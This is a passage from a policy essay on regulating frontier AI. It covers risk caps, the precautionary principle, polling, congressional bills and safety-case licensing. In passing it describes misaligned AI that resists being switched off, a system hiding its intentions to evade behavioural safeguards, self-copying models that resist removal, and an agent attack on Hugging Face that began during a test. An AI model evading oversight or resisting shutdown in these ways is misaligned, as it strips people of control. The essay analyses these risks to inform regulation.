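The objection from fairness doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Everyone would lose from one, but a few companies decide whether to take the risk and receive much of the profit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that these companies are gambling with the future of the human species (Fortune, 2026).

Under cost-benefit analysis, a project usually passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. That is tolerable when a government can tax the winners afterwards or a court can award damages, but nobody can compensate the victims of extinction.

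Sunstein's critics have made a similar point about industrial pollution. *In Harm's Way*, a 2005 review in the Catholic magazine *America*, argues that those who profit from imposing pollution are responsible for its risks, even if the public's fears are irrational. It also asks why the nuclear industry needs the Price-Anderson Act, which limits its liability for accidents, if accidents are as unlikely as Sunstein thinks. One could ask the same of an AI developer that opposes liability while estimating its own risk at almost nothing.

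One reply is that societies impose risks on people without their consent all the time. Cars, for example, endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. If each person had a veto, almost anything could be blocked, including a pause in AI development, since the patients who would die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to that either.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands unanimous consent, but it doesn't explain why a company should make the decision. Governments decide who may drive and how fast, and voters can remove them. The objection from fairness therefore supports giving the decision to a body that answers to the people at risk. That body could cap the risk, or it could weigh the risks and benefits itself.

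### If disaster is the default outcome

MIRI's own position is more drastic, because it thinks there is nothing to balance. It expects superintelligent AI to pursue objectives persistently, since that makes such systems useful. It also thinks current training methods shape a system's behavior without reliably giving it the goals its developers want. On this view, a system with almost any other goal would come into conflict with people, who use resources it could use and might try to switch it off, and the system would win. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively, and they want development to stop until scientists agree that it can continue safely.

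If they are right, a loss of competitiveness isn't a real cost, because the winner of the race would die along with everyone else.

But at those odds, ordinary weighing would nearly always lead to the same conclusion. With a 90% chance of catastrophe, the release in the example has an expected loss of 900,000 against a benefit of 100. MIRI disagrees with defenders of balancing mainly about the probability, and its estimate requires confidence in each of several steps. Suppose there are four: that the system pursues goals, that they are the wrong ones, that these goals threaten people, and that people can't stop it. Someone who gives each step a 97.5% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 90% overall, while someone who gives each step 60% arrives at about 13%. MIRI doesn't calculate its figure this way, but the comparison shows how moderate doubts about each step can lead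 to a large disagreement.

Most AI researchers give much lower figures. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. MIRI's argument also concerns superintelligence built with something like today's methods, so it doesn't show that releasing the next, weaker model would be disastrous, unless that model brings superintelligence closer.

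Someone who weighs risks against benefits could still accept a risk as large as the one MIRI fears, as Bostrom's 97% figure shows. People who want a cap can reasonably distrust a method that allows this, even if it does so only under unusual assumptions.

### Why precaution can forbid everything

The best-known alternative to cost-benefit analysis is the precautionary principle. Its strong form requires regulating a risky activity even if nobody has shown that it is likely to do significant harm, and it makes the people who create the risk prove that the activity is safe.

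*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects this strong form as "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke also kills people. Releasing an AI model might help a terrorist make a virus, but withholding it might delay a vaccine. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful mainly because its users notice one set of dangers and neglect the side effects of regulation.

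However, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports a narrower rule that calls for special precautions against worst-case outcomes. Sunstein gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that are expensive now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And in some cases there is genuine uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

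The narrower rule mostly avoids paralysis because ordinary losses, such as a company losing revenue or even a country getting a new medicine a year late, don't trigger it. The problem returns if delay could itself lead to a catastrophe, for instance because a less careful country builds the same system first, or because a pandemic breaks out that better AI could have stopped. A government then has to compare two catastrophic risks, which it can't do with Sunstein's rule.

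In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome when the dangers are realistic and three other conditions hold: people can't estimate the probabilities reliably, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Frontier AI arguably meets the first two of these three. Whether it meets the third depends on who is choosing, since sick and poor people have more to gain from faster progress.

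### What a cap changes

A legal cap of 1 in 10,000 wouldn't settle the argument between the two assessors in the example, because one puts the risk of the release at a tenth of the cap and the other at a hundred times the cap. So it makes little sense to reject weighing because nobody knows the probability and then propose a cap on that same probability.

A cap removes the value of the release from the decision. If a rival's launch raised the release's value to the company from 100 to 10,000, a company that weighed its own gain against the danger could accept a risk of 1 in 100, but the cap would stay at 1 in 10,000. This protects the decision from competition, which was the problem in the race models. It also ignores real benefits, so a model that might cure cancer would have to meet the same limit as one that writes advertisements.

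The burden of proof matters even more. When estimates of the risk range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, neither the regulator nor the developer can prove its case. The release therefore goes ahead if the regulator has to prove that the risk exceeds the cap in order to stop it, but not if the developer has to prove that the risk is below the cap.

Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. A government that weighs risks against benefits could also put the burden of proof on developers, by requiring them to prove that the benefits of a release exceed its risks. Critics who want a cap may therefore get much of what they want from shifting the burden of proof.

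A cap can also fail if it applies only to each release separately. If every release is allowed a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe and the industry makes 200 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe can reach about 2%, even if every developer obeys the law. A cap on each release therefore needs a limit on the total risk as well.

### Laws that keep cost out of the first decision

Several governments already fix a minimum level of safety before they consider cost. The Atomic Energy Act requires American nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to the public. In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when deciding whether to require additional safety measures.

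The distinction mattered after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The commission ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the equipment was worth its price. It did weigh costs when it considered requiring filters on the vents of some reactors, and it dropped the idea in 2015. But the law doesn't define "adequate", so a commission worried about the industry's costs could class more measures as optional without mentioning money.

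American air-quality law has the same weakness. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets national standards for common pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". States can consider cost later, when they choose how to meet the standards.

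For some pollutants, however, scientists have found no safe level, and the agency can't set every limit at zero. It has to judge how much harm is acceptable, and unstated concerns about cost can influence that judgment. Politicians can also intervene openly. In 2011 President Obama asked the agency to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered, and the agency didn't tighten the limit until 2015.

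British safety law combines a cap with weighing. Ziosi and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Regulators allow a risk above the upper limit only in exceptional circumstances. Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Since a 1949 Court of Appeal decision about a coal mine, an employer required to do what is "reasonably practicable" has been able to refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The employer may therefore have to take a precaution that costs more than its benefits are worth. If regulators took "grossly disproportionate" to mean a factor of ten, a company would have to spend up to $10 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm. If the authorities prosecute,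 the company has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

The British rule suits frontier AI better than a pure cap in one respect, because a developer just below the limit still has to keep reducing the risk. The rule is also better than plain balancing, because no commercial gain can justify a risk above the limit. But all of these laws deal with dangers that regulators can measure reasonably well, using hospital records or decades of experience with reactors. They also deal with harms that a government would survive, so it could correct its rules afterwards.

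### Putting a number on the danger from AI

Russell proposed a specific cap in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

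Russell's numbers are less precise than they seem. His conclusion implies a present risk of about 0.1%, but the same interview cites estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive and 25% from Amodei, which would make AI at least ten million times too dangerous. That comparison is rough, because the nuclear figure is for one year and their estimates are for an unstated period. His cap on extinction risk is also only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown. Even a meltdown that killed 8,000 people would kill only a millionth as many as extinction, so a cap in proportion to the deaths would be about 1 in 10 trillion. His figure is a judgement about what people should tolerate, and he couldn't have derived it from the nuclear one by arithmetic alone.

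No developer had adopted a limit of this kind by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that none defined acceptable risk by both severity and probability. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it held back a model. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and gave no criteria for accepting the risk.

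Most developers instead tie their safeguards to what a model can do. These capability thresholds are easier to test, but as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on things like how many people want to misuse the model and what other resources they can get. The EU's code of practice goes further by asking companies to define which risks they accept and to leave a safety margin in case their tests miss a capability or their safeguards fail. But it lets them express a risk in words such as "moderate" rather than numbers. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, allows a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

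Nobody could confirm a failure rate below one in a billion hours by flying, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

An AI developer could try to combine filters, monitoring and restricted access in the same way. But the calculation works only if the safeguards fail independently. A single technique might defeat several at once, and a system that had learned to hide its intentions might get past every safeguard that relies on watching its behaviour.

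Researchers have made some progress with misuse, where they can break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that terrorists succeed with a biological weapon, and that a new model makes three of the necessary steps easier. If it raises the chance of success at each of those steps by a fifth, the yearly risk becomes about 1 in 2,900. If it makes success at each four times as likely, the yearly risk becomes about 1 in 78. Experts could therefore disagree about whether the model exceeds most caps because of differences over single steps that they might consider fairly modest.

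Loss of control has no past cases from which to estimate even the starting figure, and surveys are a poor substitute. The median answer among the Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median, though people who attend a talk on the subject are probably more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

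All of these estimates are far above Russell's cap, so experts could conclude that superintelligence built today would exceed it without agreeing on a figure. It is much harder to say whether a particular model would exceed it. If the burden of proof were on the developer, a cap of 1 in 100 million would prohibit any model that might plausibly escape human control, because no existing test could show that the risk was so small. Someone who proposes that cap is in effect proposing a ban until the science improves, and needs to show that the ban is worth what people would lose by it.

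Regulators could use numerical limits less directly by deciding what yearly risk is tolerable, identifying which capabilities would probably push the risk above that level without stronger safeguards, and requiring those safeguards. The estimates would still be rough, but regulators would make them before any particular release, when no company was yet losing money by waiting.

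## Could stricter rules be passed?

Many defenders of balancing doubt that a government could find the votes to cap the risk from frontier AI or to make developers prove that their models are safe. They argue that a strict bill that fails protects nobody, while a moderate law at least creates an office whose staff learn how developers work and can enforce tougher rules later. Campaigners who ask for too much may also provoke a backlash that blocks the moderate law.

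This claim is about what will pass, so even someone who would prefer a cap could accept it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) applies similar reasoning to the US Congress that meets in January 2027. He writes that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation, but that their bills will have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers a light touch. He sees this as a chance to pass light rules that address the main worries without sacrificing innovation.

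California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later, which seems to support the claim. But SB 53 drew on advice from experts whom Newsom had turned to because of the fight over SB 1047, so the failed attempt to pass a stricter law may have helped produce the lighter one.

### What voters tell pollsters

Lawmakers who voted for strict rules wouldn't be defying public opinion. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He doesn't name the pollster, but Gallup got much the same result when it surveyed about 3,000 adults in spring 2025. Given a choice, about 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing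 AI as quickly as possible even with fewer such rules.

Gallup's question slightly favours the rules because it leaves out China and mentions data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. It also doesn't specify how much slower AI would develop, so somebody who would accept a month's delay and somebody who wants a ten-year pause would give the same answer.

Other polls have found similar views. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). That was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the demand for regulation didn't begin with the summer's incidents. In September, an AP-NORC poll reported by AP found that 64% thought AI was developing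 "too fast". Wiblin gives a similar figure, 67%, and says only 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

It is harder to tell how much people care. In the congressional elections of November 2026, 56% of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report a similar majority from NBC's exit poll. But the question combines AI with data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and water. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and the 56% would include people angry about power bills as well as people afraid of extinction. Voters can also call several issues major factors. Wiblin, who would like AI to have mattered more, guesses that it was the fourth or fifth most important cause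 of the result.

Even overwhelming public support doesn't guarantee votes in Congress. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans favoured wider background checks for gun buyers, yet the Senate proposal got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to choose a candidate on that issue alone. The AI polls suggest that voters wouldn't punish a politician for supporting strict rules, but they are much weaker evidence on whether voters would punish one for opposing them.

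### The votes a strict bill needs

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Lau and colleagues put their majority at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. A bill that every Democrat supported would still need four Republican votes, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them.

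Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 11 Republican senators (a quarter of them) and up to 31 Republican representatives (less than a fifth). That much Republican support is conceivable, but members of Congress seldom vote against a president of their own party on something he cares about.

On 14 September, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But his administration controlled model releases in June, which suggests that he may object less to the government having the power to stop a model than to a law that binds the government.

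Some Republicans already want more regulation than he does. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI and several endorsements from Trump, led the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have had developers audited and let the government suspend a model in an emergency. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

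Wiblin still doesn't expect two thirds of Congress to support the rules he thinks are necessary, which would slow the race while AI is around human level. He expects more agreement on whistleblower protection, incident reports, kill switches and making companies protect their models from Chinese theft. Congress could also put some AI measures into the yearly defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both want to use this year's bill to restrict chip sales to China.

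The defence bill would be a useful way to fund the government's AI testers, but less suitable for a licensing system that the president opposes, because the bill passes only when negotiators from both parties want it to.

States can also pass their own AI laws without Trump's signature, unless Congress takes away their power to do so. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships.

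### Money and the companies' own bills

Parts of the AI industry have spent heavily to keep rules light. Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single, permissive national standard and has opposed candidates who want stricter laws. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards.

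Campaigners for a halt have started to spend as well. In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million and modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director thinks a halt to frontier development would give Congress time to write good laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed that in the midterms.

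It isn't clear how many votes this money changes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House in November, so sponsoring a strict bill at least didn't end his career. He ran in San Francisco, though, and a Republican in a close race might reasonably worry more.

Industry money can also shape bills before anyone votes on them. In October Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop.

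Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his 30 November outline included independent tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. It is not yet clear which version Anthropic's lobbyists will support. But a leading developer has now publicly asked for a power to block its own models, which makes it harder to argue that merely proposing one will unite the industry against regulation.

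### Three bills on the table

In early December 2026, three federal proposals on frontier AI went well beyond disclosure. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The comparison below mostly follows Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

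| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a developer need approval before release? | No | No general licence, but models must meet government safety standards | Yes |
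| What happens to stronger state laws? | They stay in force | They stay in force | They stay in force |
| Republican sponsor | None so far | Celeste Maloy | None |

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer whose model might help somebody make a virus would need approval before releasing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before anyone used it, even inside the company, and the commerce secretary could then block its release.

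The FRONTIER Act would leave more to the company and its auditors. As introduced in July, it let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". That is hard to establish when the testers don't know how much the model helps. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defended that version because it wouldn't write detailed technical standards into law. Instead, independent organisations licensed by the government would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and they could change their methods as AI changed.

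The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research. The Act could therefore become the kind of common rule on speed that the race models support, at least for American developers. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through behaviour nobody intended.

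However, most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, but Wiblin thinks AI could take over all AI research as early as 2027. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but the secretary serves the president, and an administration that thinks the danger is a hoax may not use a power to block models.

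The sponsors describe these bills in much the same terms that defenders of balancing use. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff said that profit and a "collective action problem" make voluntary safeguards insufficient, but he also wanted oversight that doesn't stifle innovation or weaken the United States against China. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. So it seems a politician can talk about balance and still propose that the government hold back a model.

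### How much the bills prove

Federal bills have quickly become stricter, most clearly in their treatment of state laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed this ban to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In under six months, the broad ban on state regulation, which had seemed necessary to pass any federal law, had disappeared from all three main proposals.

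LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July bill. Obernolte, its leading Republican, hasn't formally joined the stricter revised version, though Trahan is still talking to him. This is good evidence for the feasibility claim, because the change lost the bill his support, at least for now.

But the milder version hadn't got far either. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing. Eleven less contentious bills from the same package had cleared a House committee in July, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. Even a moderate bill also has to get through committees that guard their territory, and some incoming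 Democratic leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel that might take over part of their work.

The three bills refute the claim that lawmakers will propose only light duties, but they don't show that Congress will pass heavier ones. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and overriding a veto could take more than forty Republican votes across the two houses. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

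Strict rules may be infeasible mainly while particular people hold office. In California and New York, the governors, not the legislatures, kept bans on releasing dangerous models from becoming law. In Washington, too, the president may be a bigger obstacle than the Senate's 60-vote rule. That is a good reason to expect little before 2029, but not to treat balance as a permanent limit. The European Union has already given its regulator the power to withdraw a frontier model, so democratic politics doesn't rule out such rules.

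### When a moderate law gets in the way

Critics of compromise also worry that passing a weak law could leave too little political will to pass a stronger one. Politicians could say they had dealt with AI, and voters might turn to other issues. Hashim feared that Anthropic's October draft could prevent stronger regulation in this way while the risks kept growing.

Whether to accept a moderate law depends on how much it would reduce the chance of a strict one. Suppose, for illustration, that a moderate law would remove 10% of the danger and a strict one 50%. Congress could pass the moderate law now, and it has a 30% chance of passing the strict one in two years. If it holds out for the strict law, the expected reduction in danger is 15%. If it passes the moderate law first, and this doesn't affect the later vote, the expected reduction is 22%. Holding out is better only if the moderate law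 would cut the strict one's chances from 30% to below 12.5%.

Complacency alone probably wouldn't have much effect, since Illinois required yearly audits even after California had settled for disclosure. A federal law that overrides stronger state laws could do much more damage, because it would block the only way to pass stricter rules without the president's signature. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Supporters of a single national law reply that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a fair point about paperwork, but a federal minimum doesn't prevent states from copying one another, as New York did.

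A moderate law can also reassure people about a danger it doesn't cover. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's account implies that the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while the attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

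### What the next incident could change

Wiblin thinks the events that did most to build support for regulation in Congress were the Hugging Face attack and the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". He guesses that it will take something at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. That might be an AI system that disrupts services people use every day, or one that nobody can fully shut down.

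Wiblin expects the politics to be very different after such an event. Lawmakers now try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want them to interfere. Many of the people writing the law would know little about AI. They would also need a simple message, which he expects to be "ban superintelligence", already the aim of the Sanders and Casar bill.

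Waiting for an accident to build support for stricter rules is not a reliable plan. The accident would have to be bad enough to change votes but mild enough to recover from, and the first serious loss of control might be too severe to recover from. Five months after the alarming Hugging Face attack, Congress still hadn't passed a law in response. A law written in a few angry weeks could also penalize the wrong companies or set limits that do little to reduce the danger.

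That risk is a reason to write strict bills before Congress has the votes to pass them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking experts for comments on their draft, and objections raised now could improve rules that Congress adopts later under pressure. If the bill fails in 2027, it will protect nobody that year, but lawmakers will have a draft to start from if they suddenly get the votes.

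## What could take the place of balancing?

Even with enough votes for stricter rules, legislators would have to decide what the rules should do. Proposals range from hiring officials who could regulate AI later to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and they don't all address the same problem. For instance, better-informed officials wouldn't stop companies from racing, and a limit on the speed of development wouldn't show how dangerous a model is.

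### Preparing now and restricting later

A government that regulates AI too early may hold back something useful or write bad rules into law. If it waits for proof of danger, it may have no staff who know how to respond. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock, therefore proposes that governments avoid heavy restrictions for now but build the ability to impose them competently. Governments would require reports from developers, protect employees who warn of dangers, share information with allies and learn to test models before release. They would also write definitions that officials can update faster than a statute can be amended.

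Much of the argument depends on how long this takes. Suppose a testing office needs three years to become useful, and the danger becomes obvious in two. A government that starts now will be ready a year late, while one that waits for the danger to become obvious will be three years late.

Defenders of balancing can accept most of this. Winter and Bullock expect the measures to cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little, and they assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Regulators who weigh a model's risks now depend heavily on the developer's own estimates. The plan would give governments their own testers, who could check those estimates.

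But developers would keep racing in the meantime. Winter and Bullock would delay restrictions until it "becomes clear that regulation is needed", and for loss of control the clearest evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by choosing a trigger in advance. For example, the law could require companies to get permission before training a stronger model once testers find one that can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. But lawmakers would then have to argue about the trigger now, and the plan was meant to postpone that argument.

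Bullock doesn't seem to want to wait much longer. Common Dreams reported that in November 2026 he called for a strong federal bill along the lines of Amodei's latest essay.

The US government acted without much preparation when it restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials limited Anthropic using export controls, a tool designed for other purposes, and that after informal negotiations they lifted both companies' limits within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead, so that companies and the public know the rules beforehand.

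### Proving safety before going further

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to submit one and couldn't train or release the model until an assessor accepted it. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and, as with any safety condition, a rival's launch would not affect the formal decision.

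A developer whose model may help somebody make a virus could compare how well people plan the work with the model and with only the internet. It could also pay experts to try to get past the model's filters.

A licence required only for public release would not have applied to the worst incidents of 2026. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that those incidents happened during research and testing, before any outsider could use the models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes risk assessments and compulsory audits among five principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants an assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

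OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability.

OpenAI favours setting these levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. If the model on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and lower scores are better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become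 much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Even with a good measure, assessors would need evidence that the safeguards work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on their judgement while under great pressure to let development continue. He expects companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that blocking dangerous models can come too late, since thieves might steal a company's research methods before it built such a model.

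Whether Westover is right about the stamp of approval depends on what assessors do with a weak case. If they must refuse it, no company gets a licence for a dangerous model until the science improves, which is close to a halt. If they are allowed to accept the best argument available, licensing may change little.

Regulators in other industries have sometimes resisted companies and sometimes deferred to them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, of the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence was inadequate. She kept refusing for more than a year, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety approval for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

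Competent assessors may also disagree. Suppose three review every model, and each independently reaches the wrong conclusion one time in five. How often they approve an unsafe model or reject a safe one then depends on how many have to approve.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance of holding back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 10% | 10% |
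| All three | 0.8% | 49% |

The top row applies to a company that can keep switching auditors until one approves its model. This could happen under the White House accord, which lets each company choose its auditor. Requiring all three approvals is much safer but holds back about half of the safe models. The calculation also assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent. If all three relied on the same misleading test, their approvals would provide no more evidence of safety than one.

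Some sceptics doubt that governments could run such a system yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal framework, including risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites the blueprint never states. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, concedes that the public now relies mostly on faith in the companies, but opposes binding standards for now because policymakers probably couldn't design good ones. That is a good reason to build government capacity first, but a weaker one if AI is likely to automate AI research before officials are ready, since the companies would then make the decisions alone.

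### A limit on everyone's speed

A common rule on pace would directly address the race between developers, which is why it lowers the danger so much in the formal models. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter by employees of frontier developers, showed some support for the idea inside the industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the letter's request for "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

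Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work all signed the letter. But as Fortune (2026) explained, it asked for tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. Somebody could sign it without thinking the time had come to slow down, so it is closer to Winter and Bullock's plan than to a speed limit.

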